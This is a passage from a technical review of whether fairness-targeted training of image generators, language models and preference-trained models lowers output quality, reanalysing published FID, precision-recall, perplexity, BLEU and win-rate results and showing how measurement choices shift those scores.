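The experiment also shows that longer training alone can reduce image quality. In one run of RoentGen-v2, which had no fairness objective, FID on the validation images worsened from 90 after 8,500 steps to 150 after 30,000. The other two generators also deteriorated. Anyone who compared an early RoentGen-v2 with a late FairDiffusion would see a large loss of quality and could wrongly blame fairness for it. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing the best of 24 saved versions of every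 run.

### Skin images and brain scans

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, combined three changes to Stable Diffusion. They gave rare combinations of group and disease more weight, added a loss that compares the model's predictions for different classes, and trained the model on physicians' choices between pairs of images. Overall FID improved on all three kinds of image they tried, and the group FIDs moved closer together:

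| Images | Groups | Overall FID | Variance of group FIDs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Three skin tones | 10.1% lower | 862.2 → 317.3 | 39% lower |
| Chest X-rays | Men, women | 13.0% lower | 11.8 → 4.0 | 42% lower |
| Brain MRI | Under 75, 75 and over | 3.0% lower | 16.5 → 2.0 | 65% lower |

The last column is calculated from the variances. Because variance is in squared units, it falls by a larger percentage than the gap between groups does. On brain scans, the variance fell by 88%, while the gap between the two age groups fell by 65%.

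Li and colleagues conclude that minority groups now get "the same high fidelity" as majority groups. That is too strong for skin images, where the remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 FID points. A lower variance, like a smaller gap, does not show which groups improved, and neither does the better overall FID. The paper charts each group's FID but gives only the variances as numbers.

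Its statement that "the fairness gain does not come from pushing down the stronger subgroup" is about classifiers trained with the generated images. In the paper's example, a chest X-ray classifier's score for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74, closer to the 0.76 that women had at the start. A classifier can get better for men even if the generator's images of women have become worse, so the statement is not evidence about image quality.

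*FairSkin* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by several of the same researchers, shows more clearly what happened to each group. The researchers used photographs of the same five skin diseases and reported FIDs for three groups, which they called Caucasian, Asian and African, although the photographs are labelled by skin type.

| Training | Caucasian | Asian | African | Average of the three | Overall FID |
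|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.96 | 87.01 | 126.22 | 98.1 | 53.19 |
| Full balancing | 81.60 | 90.51 | 122.86 | 98.3 | 49.52 |
| Square-root balancing | 84.51 | 87.00 | 122.09 | 97.9 | 50.29 |
| Class-balancing loss | 80.86 | 88.95 | 116.34 | 95.4 | 52.31 |
| FairSkin | 79.67 | 88.63 | 114.50 | 94.3 | 52.28 |

Full balancing weights each combination of group and disease by the inverse of its number of images, and square-root balancing uses the inverse of the square root of that number. FairSkin adds balancing to the class-balancing loss.

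FairSkin improved FID by 11.7 points for the worst group and 1.3 points for the best, but worsened it by 1.6 points for the Asian group. (The paper's table caption wrongly says that the Asian group's FID improved.) This is a trade-off, but a very favourable one, and the 1.6 points may be noise because there is only one set of scores per method. The gap closed mainly because the worst group improved, which is close to the opposite of levelling down.

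Full balancing had the best overall FID in the table, but compared with ordinary training, it made two of the three groups worse and slightly raised the average FID across groups. The mix of groups in the output can't explain this, because Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 images for every combination of group and disease with every method. Errors in different groups may have partly cancelled out when the images were pooled. A developer who looked only at overall FID would have picked full balancing and missed that FairSkin did more for the worst group.

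The two papers also show how much a percentage reduction depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues cut the variance from 604 to 327 (46%), and Li and colleagues cut it from 862 to 317 (63%). If both calculated variance the same way, the two systems ended up about equally fair, and most of the newer system's larger reduction comes from its higher baseline. The difference in baselines is puzzling because both papers report identical fairness scores for the classifiers trained with the baseline's images.

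All of these FIDs are based on very little data. Each combination of group and disease had between 12 and 412 photographs, and Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the photographs for validation and testing. They rightly compare methods only within a group, because such small samples inflate FID by different amounts in different groups.

### Rare classes of objects

With objects, researchers can deliberately create an imbalance and still have plenty of real images to score against. *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the CIFAR-100 photo collection with 500 training images in the most common class and 5 in the rarest. The researchers compared the generated images with the full, balanced collection, so rare and common classes counted equally.

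| Training | FID | Recall | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.38 | 0.52 | 13.11 |
| Classes sampled equally | 10.50 | 0.49 | 12.60 |
| Classes sampled by square root of size | 9.72 | 0.47 | 13.47 |
| Class-balancing loss | 6.26 | 0.57 | 13.24 |

The Inception Score is higher when a classifier classifies each image with high confidence and the images together cover many classes. Qin and colleagues use it mainly to measure fidelity.

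Sampling the classes equally made FID 42% worse, even though the test weighted rare and common classes equally. Under equal sampling, the model was trained on each picture from the rarest class 100 times as often as on each picture from the most common class. It probably memorised the rarest class's five pictures, and it trained less on everything else. The overall scores do not show which of these did more damage.

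The class-balancing loss works differently. It takes a noisy picture, asks the model to denoise it once under its true label and once under another label drawn at random, and penalises the difference. Rare classes can then borrow what the model has learned about common ones. Qin and colleagues tried drawing the second label in three ways:

| Labels drawn | FID | Recall | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
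| In proportion to the data | 6.26 | 0.57 | 13.24 |
| By square root of class size | 6.00 | 0.59 | 13.00 |
| Equally | 6.10 | 0.64 | 12.29 |

Drawing labels equally gave the most variety and the lowest fidelity, and the milder choice gave the best FID. All three had better FID and recall than ordinary training, so choosing among them means trading variety against fidelity while keeping an overall gain in quality.

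The milder choice, drawing labels in proportion, is not always better. When the researchers applied the loss to a model that had already finished training on the same data, drawing labels equally gave an FID of 5.85, against 6.20 for drawing them in proportion, and barely lowered the Inception Score. When they adapted a model from the balanced CIFAR-100 to an unbalanced collection with ten classes, ordinary fine-tuning gave an FID of 5.39. Drawing labels equally worsened it to 5.90, while drawing them in proportion improved it to 5.05.

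The loss improved per-class FID most for the rarest classes. The gains were consistent from about the 40th most common class onward, where each class has fewer than 80 pictures. They were less regular among the more common classes, so FID may have worsened slightly for a few of those.

More surprisingly, the loss also helped when there were no rare classes. On the full CIFAR-100, where every class has 500 pictures, it improved FID from 3.11 to 2.72. Some of its benefit is therefore a general improvement to the generator that has nothing to do with fairness.

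Newer work separates common classes from rare ones more explicitly. In *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025) report improving rare classes without harming common ones on several datasets, including an unbalanced version of ImageNet in which the class "red wine" has only 13 pictures. One loss keeps the model's predictions with a label close to its predictions without one, mostly at the noisiest steps, where pictures of different classes look similar. A second loss pushes the internal representations of different pictures apart to keep the output varied.

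This seems to conflict with CORAL, the method of Rodriguez and colleagues, which separates classes instead of bringing them together. But CORAL acts most strongly at low noise, while the class-balancing loss and the newer method act most strongly at high noise. All three are compatible with a model that shares broad layout between classes early in denoising and keeps each class's details separate later.

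### What separates the cases with a cost

Whether the cost appears depends partly on the type of fairness method. Reweighting and resampling alter how much the model learns from each example but give it no new way to use the examples. They worsened results for two of the three groups on skin images, damaged overall quality on the unbalanced CIFAR-100 and made little clear difference on chest X-rays. CompDiff and the class-balancing loss change what the model can learn about one group from the others, and both improved overall quality. In terms of the earlier theory, reweighting can at best reach a better point on the existing frontier, while a better design can move the frontier.

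Most of the researchers who report the broad improvements invented the methods that produced them, so they had a strong incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the reweighting they compared it with. Ibrahim and colleagues partly address this problem by using equal budgets and repeated runs, but they were also comparing their own method with a rival's.

The effect on quality also depends on the starting model. The face generators of Vérine and colleagues already had a very low FID, and almost any further training was likely to worsen it. The medical generators started as general-purpose models that had to learn what an X-ray looks like, and a better design could still cut their FID by 15%. When fairness-targeted training improves such models, the gain may be due as much to their weak starting point as to the fairness targeting.

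A third difference is the size of the smallest group. On faces, where the two groups were similar in size, reweighting barely changed FID. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, where the weights of the rarest and most common classes differed by a factor of 100, FID got much worse. The models and datasets also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the risk that a model memorises pictures when training repeats the same few.

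Some developers now plan for this loss of quality when they design their methods. *LightFair* (2025) adjusts only the text encoder of an image generator and adds a separate sampling procedure to limit the effect on image quality. Equal quality between groups is one of its stated aims.

Most of these experiments differ in method, data and starting model all at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The chest X-ray experiments are the best exception, because FairDiffusion and CompDiff had the same data, starting model and budget. FairDiffusion's reweighting left both overall quality and the differences between groups about the same. CompDiff's redesign improved quality for nearly every group, but the differences between groups again stayed about the same.

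## What happens in text generators?

In the face generators, min-max training nearly closed the gap between men and women but worsened FID. In language models, the gaps started larger and closed only in part, while overall quality changed little. The results for text depend heavily on how researchers define the gap and the worst group. Measured with a different formula, one model that writes biographies becomes less equal instead of more equal. In multilingual models, which language counts as worst-served can depend on the baseline.

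### Biographies of men and women

Vérine and colleagues had four small language models write the summary section of a Wikipedia article about a person. Two were chat versions of LLaMA 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The other two were 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, one only pretrained and one also tuned to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the models on six passes through the real biographies, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

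They converted every real and generated biography into a vector with a text-embedding model, then estimated precision and recall as they had for faces. They assigned each text to a group by counting words such as "he" and "her". High precision here means that generated texts resemble real biographies, not that they are accurate. One sample from LLaMA 3B makes the impossible claim that a baseball pitcher was in the Yankees' starting rotation for "only 18 of his 17 seasons".

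| Model | Training | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | Pretrained | 55.68 | 76.86 | 77.03 | 65.57 |
| LLaMA 1B | Min-max | 54.79 | 74.34 | 77.11 | 69.39 |
| LLaMA 3B | Pretrained | 53.06 | 78.43 | 87.40 | 72.34 |
| LLaMA 3B | Min-max | 54.78 | 77.05 | 85.76 | 72.89 |
| Gemma, pretrained only | Pretrained | 66.22 | 87.12 | 97.03 | 84.90 |
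| Gemma, pretrained only | Min-max | 67.98 | 87.11 | 97.36 | 85.70 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | Pretrained | 62.59 | 84.89 | 96.78 | 90.28 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | Min-max | 63.97 | 85.62 | 96.08 | 89.79 |

The split noted earlier for pretrained LLaMA 3B appears in every row: women have the higher precision and men the higher recall.

In LLaMA 3B, min-max training lowered each group's score on the measure where it had led and raised its score on the measure where it had trailed. Women's precision fell by 1.4 points while men's rose by 1.7, and men's recall fell by 1.6 points while women's rose by 0.6. About three quarters of the reduction in the recall gap therefore came from the drop in men's recall.

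The smaller LLaMA shows levelling down on precision, which fell for both groups but more for women. In the same model, women's recall rose by 3.8 points, the largest gain for a worst group in the table, while men's recall did not change. Pretrained Gemma is close to a Pareto improvement, because three scores rose and the fourth fell by only 0.01. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, both groups gained precision and lost recall.

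Overall quality changed little. The sum of overall precision and recall fell by 0.5 to 1.8 points in three models and rose by 0.8 points in pretrained Gemma. Without repeated training runs, changes this small could easily be due to chance, and so could many of the changes in the group scores.

It is unclear whether the models labelled "pretrained" had any ordinary fine-tuning on biographies, but the samples suggest that they did. The pretrained and reweighted versions of LLaMA 1B both produced a biography of Joseph Louis Casimir Czerniak, an apparently fictitious Polish prime minister, in nearly the same words. The two texts would probably differ more if only one model had received the six passes of fine-tuning. If both were fine-tuned, this experiment has the control that the face experiment lacked, and the differences between the models come mainly from how training weighted the groups.

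Vérine and colleagues also tried conditional training, which names the gender in the prompt. It lowered overall precision by 4.6 to 6.5 points in all four models, but neither group's precision fell by more than 2.1 points.

### Two formulas for the gap

Vérine and colleagues summarise inequality in one number that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, but they calculate it differently for text and for images. For text they add the two absolute gaps between men ($m$) and women ($w$):

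$$|P_m-P_w|+|R_m-R_w|$$

For images they add each group's precision and recall first, and then take the gap between the sums:

$$|(P_m+R_m)-(P_w+R_w)|$$

The two formulas agree when the same group leads on both measures. In all the biography results, a different group leads on each measure, so the two gaps partly cancel in the second formula, as they did for faces. For pretrained LLaMA 1B, the first formula gives 32.65 and the second gives 9.72.

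| Model | Added gaps: pretrained | Reweighted | Min-max | Gap between sums: pretrained | Reweighted | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 32.65 | 30.50 | 27.28 | 9.72 | 12.08 | 11.83 |
| LLaMA 3B | 40.43 | 35.16 | 35.13 | 10.31 | 10.59 | 9.40 |
| Gemma, pretrained only | 33.03 | 31.38 | 30.79 | 8.77 | 7.97 | 7.47 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 28.81 | 27.11 | 27.93 | 15.80 | 14.72 | 15.36 |

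Min-max training widened the gap between women and men in LLaMA 1B, as measured by the image formula. Women already had the higher sum and gained another 1.3 points, while men lost 0.8. In the other three models, min-max training narrowed the gap under both formulas.

Reweighting reduced the gap in all four text models that Vérine and colleagues tested, as measured by the formula they used for text. The average reduction was 2.7 points, against 3.4 for min-max training, and reweighting did better than min-max training in the instruction-tuned Gemma. These results do not support their conclusion that min-max training is the only method they tested that systematically reduces disparities.

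The image formula fits their definition of equal quality, which compares one divergence per group, because the sum of precision and recall counts as a single divergence. But the formula can give zero for a generator that writes varied nonsense about men and realistic, repetitive text about women. Adding the absolute gaps in precision and recall would expose that difference. It would also have changed the comparison for faces. In the VP model, reweighting and min-max training practically tied on the gap between sums, but the absolute gaps add up to 4.1 for reweighting and 0.3 for min-max training.

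### The worst-served language

Michel and colleagues tested min-max training on a harder problem in 2021, with many groups of very unequal size. They trained language models on web text in the languages of a 40-language benchmark, except Tagalog, which their corpus lacked. Each model saw about 39 billion tokens. They report ordinary perplexity and also relative perplexity, which compares the shared model with a model trained on one language alone:

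$$\text{relative perplexity}_i=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_i-\mathrm{PPL}_i^{\text{alone}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_i^{\text{alone}}}$$

A relative perplexity of 100% means that the shared model's perplexity is twice that of the single-language model.

| Training | Average perplexity | Worst perplexity | Average relative (%) | Worst relative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the data | 48.7 | 135.5 | 358.3 | 1170.7 |
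| Common mixing ($\alpha=0.3$) | 24.0 | 41.2 | 130.6 | 213.7 |
| Equal mixing | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128.2 | 198.1 |
| Min-max | 24.5 | 35.1 | 142.7 | 286.7 |
| Min-max with a baseline | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127.3 | 168.5 |
| Lookahead-DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126.0 | 191.7 |
| One model per language | 10.6 | 25.3 | 0 | 0 |

Min-max training had the lowest worst-language perplexity of any shared model, 35.1 compared with 41.2 for common mixing. Average perplexity rose by only 2%, from 24.0 to 24.5. On these two measures, min-max training seems to help the worst group with little loss in average quality.

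The last column shows the opposite result, with min-max training doing worse than common mixing. Under min-max training, one language had a perplexity 286.7% higher than that of its own single-language model, or nearly four times as high. Under common mixing, the largest such gap was 213.7%.

Michel and colleagues report only averages and worst cases, but these are enough to infer which kind of language did worse. No language had a perplexity above 35.1 under min-max training, so a language whose perplexity had almost quadrupled must have started at about 9.1 or lower. The perplexity of the hardest language, 25.3 on its own, can have risen by at most 39%. Min-max training thus protected languages with a high perplexity and neglected at least one that was easy to predict.

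Lookahead-DRO, the paper's own method, had the best average on both scales. But its worst perplexity, 55.5, was higher than that of every other shared model except the one trained in proportion to the data. Its worst relative score was only slightly better than that of equal mixing, 191.7% against 198.1%.

Given the *ATLAS* findings described earlier, these figures may overstate the conflict between languages in newer, larger models.

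### Why the baseline decides who is worst

The two scales give different results because each language's loss $\ell_i$ includes the entropy of its text, which no model can remove. Plain min-max training compares the full losses, so it can treat a language as one the model handles poorly merely because its text is hard to predict.

Relative perplexity removes most of this effect. It equals $\exp(\ell_i-\ell_i^{\text{alone}})-1$, so it ranks languages by how much their loss exceeds the single-language model's loss. Min-max training with a baseline minimises the largest such excess. As expected, it had the best worst-case relative perplexity, but one of the poorer worst-case scores in absolute perplexity.

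Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) had already found the same problem with topics in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They wanted one model to do well on both restaurant reviews and news. Perplexity on reviews was 32 for a model trained only on reviews, but 43 for a model trained on 10% reviews and 90% news. When they trained on the topics with the highest raw loss, training focused almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories.

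Suppose there are only two possible reviews and four possible news sentences, all equally likely within their genre. A model that gives each genre half its probability assigns $1/4$ to each review and $1/8$ to each news sentence. News has a higher loss than reviews, 2.08 against 1.39, only because its entropy is higher, 1.39 against 0.69. The excess loss, which is the loss minus the entropy, is 0.69 for both. Min-max training on the raw losses would move probability to news until every review and news sentence had $1/6$. The raw losses would then be equal at 1.79, but the excess would be 1.10 for reviews and only 0.41 for news.

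Oren and colleagues subtracted an estimate of each topic's entropy, taken from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Overestimating every topic's entropy by the same amount does not affect the ranking of topics, but the ranking changes again if the simple model suits some topics better than others. In their experiment, the full method, which also capped each topic's weight, reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training.

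A bad baseline can also remove the benefit. In *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021) subtracted the losses of an earlier translation model, the baseline, from those of the model in training. They tested two baselines on a collection of TED talks, one trained in proportion to the data and one that sampled all languages about equally. For translation from English, the average score (higher is better) was 22.21 with the first baseline, 21.37 with the second and 21.46 with ordinary training. Some languages had only a few thousand sentences, and the equal-sampling model had fitted these perfectly. Its training losses set an unrealistic target, so the method kept giving those languages too much weight.

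### Limiting how far the weights can move

Zhou and colleagues also point out that plain min-max training gives little weight to groups other than the worst-off one. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three languages, and another has 1.0 on all three. Min-max training would select the second, although it is far worse for two languages and only slightly better for the third.

Their alternative restricts the weights. The worst-case weights $q$ must stay near the data shares $p$:

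$$\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right)^2\le\rho$$

For small $\rho$, the method minimises the average loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses across languages. With equal shares and $\rho=0.1$, this total is $0.43+0.21=0.64$ for the first model and 1.0 for the second, so the method selects the first.

The comparison of the methods covered translation between English and four languages with very different amounts of data. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation.

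| Direction and training | German (50%) | French (36%) | Tamil (10%) | Turkish (4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, ordinary | 29.98 | 30.32 | 15.81 | 19.85 | 23.99 |
| Into English, min-max | 26.72 | 29.13 | 15.78 | 21.89 | 23.38 |
| Into English, limited weights | 29.67 | 31.75 | 16.48 | 22.33 | 25.06 |
| From English, ordinary | 23.82 | 33.09 | 9.28 | 13.29 | 19.87 |
| From English, min-max | 20.81 | 29.43 | 10.29 | 15.52 | 19.01 |
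| From English, limited weights | 23.45 | 33.16 | 10.73 | 15.53 | 20.72 |

Min-max training lowered BLEU by about three points for German in each translation direction and by one to four points for French. Tamil, the language with the lowest BLEU, gained a point in one direction and did not change in the other. With limited weights, German lost less than half a point and every other language gained. BLEU was at least as high with limited weights as with min-max training for every language in both directions, so the larger losses for German and French under min-max training were unnecessary.

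Part of that advantage comes from a different training procedure. Changing the size of the gradients disturbed training, so Zhou and colleagues instead adjusted, once per pass through the data, how often the data loader drew each language. When they kept the older procedure and changed only the limit on the weights, the average was 24.57 into English and 19.99 from English. The limit therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement over min-max training.

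Mixing the languages more evenly, with a fixed exponent of 0.2 on their data sizes, is simpler and also achieved some of the gain, with averages of 24.76 and 20.29. But fixed mixing cannot adjust to how difficult each language is. In another set of languages, Korean had the most data but its loss stayed high, and the adaptive method gave it extra weight throughout. Hindi had much less data but soon reached a low loss, after which its weight fell.

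### Training on the preferences of several groups

In the experiments so far, each group was a subset of the text. Preference training raises a similar problem for groups of people who judge the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Here a group's score measures how well the responses suit its tastes, so the same response can score well with one group and badly with another.

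A single reward model averages these tastes. Suppose 90% of the majority and 20% of the minority prefer response A to response B, and the majority supplies ten times as many comparisons. The pooled data then favour A by 84% to 16% and barely reflect the minority's preference for B. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that the resulting loss for a group has a lower bound, which rises as the group's share falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

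They also measured the effect on a reward model. With equal numbers of users in two simulated groups, the model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group was ten times the size of the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

Their remedy is to learn a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and train the language model $\pi$ on the group with the lowest expected reward:

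$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and the last term keeps the model close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the group labels are unknown, the method alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each reward model on the users assigned to it.

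Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using three pairs of groups with different preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat the original, first for group A and then for group B. Group A is the majority in the ten-to-one column.

| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
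|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Second | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Third | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Compared with the ten-to-one models, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points and the majority's by 0.5 to 2.4. But its training data seems to have been evenly mixed, with 30 users from each group, so the one-to-one models are the fairer comparison. All six scores were higher than theirs too, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. GPT-4 both simulated the users and acted as the judge, and the test had only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about seven points. The results give no sign that the minority's gain lowered the majority's win rate, but they could easily miss a drop of a few points.

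The objective also brings back the baseline problem. The usual model of preferences depends only on differences in reward:

$$\Pr_u(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\sigma\big(r_u(x,y)-r_u(x,y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference into a probability. Adding 5 to every reward of one group leaves all its predicted choices unchanged, yet it can stop that group from having the lowest reward. The comparisons alone therefore do not determine which group is worst off. That depends on how developers put the rewards on a common scale.

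*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) builds on direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and weights the training by group. Any constant added to the rewards cancels out in a loss on pairs. However, a group whose members often disagree with one another will still have a higher loss, even under a perfect model.

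In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF often serves a minority group poorly when that group provides few of the comparisons. Training on the worst-off group does not help much if its reward model is wrong. Their method writes each group's reward parameters as $\theta_u=Bw_u$, where the matrix $B$ describes traits that all groups' data help to estimate and $w_u$ gives the weight that group $u$ places on each trait.

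The tests covered film reviews and school mathematics. For the reviews, the majority wanted short texts, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but gave some credit for brevity. In mathematics, the majority mainly wanted brief answers, the minority mainly wanted detailed explanations, and both gave some credit for correctness. The table gives the minority's average score (higher is better).

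| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, it hurt slightly once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the group then had enough data for its own reward model. The MaxMin scores on mathematics do not rise steadily with the minority's share, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are large.

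Mukherjee and colleagues also derive an error bound for each group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, rather than as the group's own data grows. This bound is too optimistic for very small groups, because a group's weights $w_u$ can be estimated only from its own comparisons. Their main results cover only the minority, so they do not show whether the majority's score fell when the minority's rose.

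### Reducing stereotypes

Some fairness-targeted training aims to remove stereotypes from a model's predictions instead of improving its quality for a group, but it could still make the model worse at language. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) tested this on BERT and three related models, which fill in missing words and do not normally write whole texts. Its method sorts sentences into groups automatically and trains on the largest losses within each group.

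The test used was StereoSet, which offers stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and nonsensical ways to complete a sentence. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model favours the stereotype over its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it favours a meaningful completion over nonsense.

On the smallest of Gandhi and colleagues' three training sets, the method brought the stereotype score 5 to 10 points closer to 50 than ordinary fine-tuning did. The language score was also higher in all four models, by 0.1 to 2.0 points. Across all three training sets, it was lower in only two of twelve comparisons, both with the model ALBERT and both by about two points. They fine-tuned each model only once per method, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

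RobustDebias had lower language quality than other fairness methods. For BERT, its language score was 85.4, against 87.9 for a simpler method that also trains on the largest losses, but it stereotyped less, with a stereotype score of 52.3 against 55.7. Both methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on both scores.

These language scores pool sentences about gender, race, religion and professions, so gains for some groups could hide a loss for another. StereoSet also doesn't measure how well a model handles different dialects. To find out whether training a model to avoid stereotypes harms speakers of a minority dialect, researchers would need to measure its perplexity on real text in that dialect before and after the training, and compare the change with the change after an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

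## How much of a change in score comes from the way it is measured?

The way a score is measured can change it more than a fairness method does. One steered face generator has an FID of 19.2 when researchers score 2,000 of its images and 11.6 when they score 5,000. FID also depends on which groups the reference set contains, their shares, and which network supplies the features. Errors in the group labels and how strongly a prompt steers the generator also affect scores. An apparent loss of quality from fairness training can therefore appear or disappear even when the quality of the images hasn't changed.

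### The shares in the reference set

Take FID on a single feature. Real images of group A have mean 0 and those of group B have mean 2, with variance 1 in each group, and group A supplies 80% of the real images. A generator reproduces each group perfectly but draws equally from both. The pooled real images have mean 0.4 and variance 1.64, which is 1 from within the groups and 0.64 from the distance between them. The generated images have mean 1 and variance 2. So

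$$\mathrm{FID} = (1-0.4)^2 + 1.64 + 2 - 2\sqrt{1.64\times 2} \approx 0.38.$$

The same images have an FID of 0 against a reference set with equal shares. The table adds two other generators that keep the original shares, one of which makes every value 0.5 too high.

| Generator | FID, original reference (80/20) | FID, balanced reference (50/50) | FID of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect groups, 80/20 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
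| Perfect groups, 50/50 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Values 0.5 too high, 80/20 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

If training turns the flawed generator in the last row into the perfect one with equal shares, each group's FID falls from 0.25 to 0, but the overall FID against the original data rises from 0.25 to 0.38. A developer who looked only at the overall FID would report that training for fairness had lowered quality.

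A balanced reference removes this penalty but can hide a flaw in the generator. The flawed generator has an FID of only 0.03 against the balanced reference because its values are all too high, which moves their average toward group B's, much as adding images of group B would. The group FIDs do not depend on each group's share of the images, so they show the flaw whichever overall reference the developer uses.

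Small changes in shares matter much less. Moving from 80/20 to 75/25 would give an FID of about 0.01 against the original data. Exact precision and recall do not depend on the shares, so they would stay at 100%.

### Correcting shares while damaging images

An experiment in *Debias Anything* shows that a change in group shares and a change in the images themselves can move FID in opposite directions. The method steers an existing generator during sampling without changing its weights, so it is not fairness-targeted training, but the same measurement problem arises.

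In the experiment, a face generator rarely produced faces with eyeglasses, and the researchers wanted them on half of the faces. At each steered denoising step, the method estimates how strongly each image in a batch suggests eyeglasses. It assigns the half with the highest estimates to the eyeglasses group and pushes every image toward its assigned group. The researchers resampled real photographs to contain equal numbers of people with and without eyeglasses, then computed FID against those photographs.

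The paper tests two ways of estimating whether eyeglasses are present, one using the generator's internal features and the other using a blurred preview of the finished image. The shares below are calculated from the paper's discrepancy scores.

| Steering strength | Eyeglasses, internal features | FID | Eyeglasses, blurred preview | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 16.2 | 7% | 16.2 |
| 50 | 12% | 13.8 | 7% | 16.9 |
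| 150 | 23% | 11.6 | 8% | 18.6 |
| 200 | 27% | 11.6 | 9% | 19.2 |
| 400 | 36% | 15.5 | 12% | 20.8 |
| 600 | 39% | 21.2 | 15% | 22.1 |

With the internal features, FID improves from 16.2 to 11.6 as the shares move toward the reference. It then worsens to 21.2, although the shares keep getting closer to equal, probably because stronger steering distorts the images or makes them more alike, which eventually outweighs the benefit of better shares.

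The version that uses internal features produces eyeglasses on 12% of faces at strength 50, with an FID of 13.8. The version that uses the preview produces the same share at strength 400, with an FID of 20.8. Because the shares are equal, the seven-point gap must come from other differences between the images.

Some of those differences may involve other attributes. As steering with the internal features became stronger, the gender split among the generated faces went from about 57/43 to 74/26. Part of this shift could match the reference set, since people with eyeglasses may not have the same gender split as everyone else. The sweep used one set of 5,000 images per setting. Its scores combine faces with and without eyeglasses, so they don't show which group the damage affected.

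Steering has little to correct when the shares start nearly equal. In the same generator, moving the gender split from 57/43 to almost exactly 50/50 improved FID from 6.31 to 6.24 at the weakest setting and worsened it to 8.08 at the strongest.

Differences between reference sets can also make published results hard to reproduce. The researchers reran a competing method, Score Guidance, and got different numbers from those in the original paper. They suspect the two papers used different reference sets.

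One paper evaluated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an existing protocol that compares generated images of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists with the FFHQ photographs. It measured an FID of 117.1 for the unsteered model, while an earlier paper reported 120.1. On race, its method has the best FID in the comparison, 114.7 against 116.9 for the runner-up. This lead of 2.2 points is smaller than the 3.0-point difference between the two measurements of the unsteered model.

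### Does a stable quality score mean that no group lost quality?

Several methods for changing group shares come with a claim that image quality stays the same. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, make this claim for Fair-GRPO, which fine-tunes a text-to-image model by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model draws a batch of images, and a classifier assigns each one a gender, an age group and a race. An image then earns a reward that is higher the rarer its group is in the batch. For an attribute with two groups, with $N$ images in the batch and $N_k$ of them in group $k$, the reward is about

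$$\log\frac{N-N_k}{N_k}.$$

If eight of ten images show men, each image of a man receives a reward of −1.39 and each image of a woman receives +1.39. A blurred image of a woman receives the same reward as a sharp one if the classifier labels both as women. A separate penalty keeps the model close to the original, which helps preserve quality but also tends to preserve any quality gaps the original had.

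| Model | Fairness index | FID | Match with the prompt (CLIP) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.655 | 165.4 | 0.220 | 5.786 |
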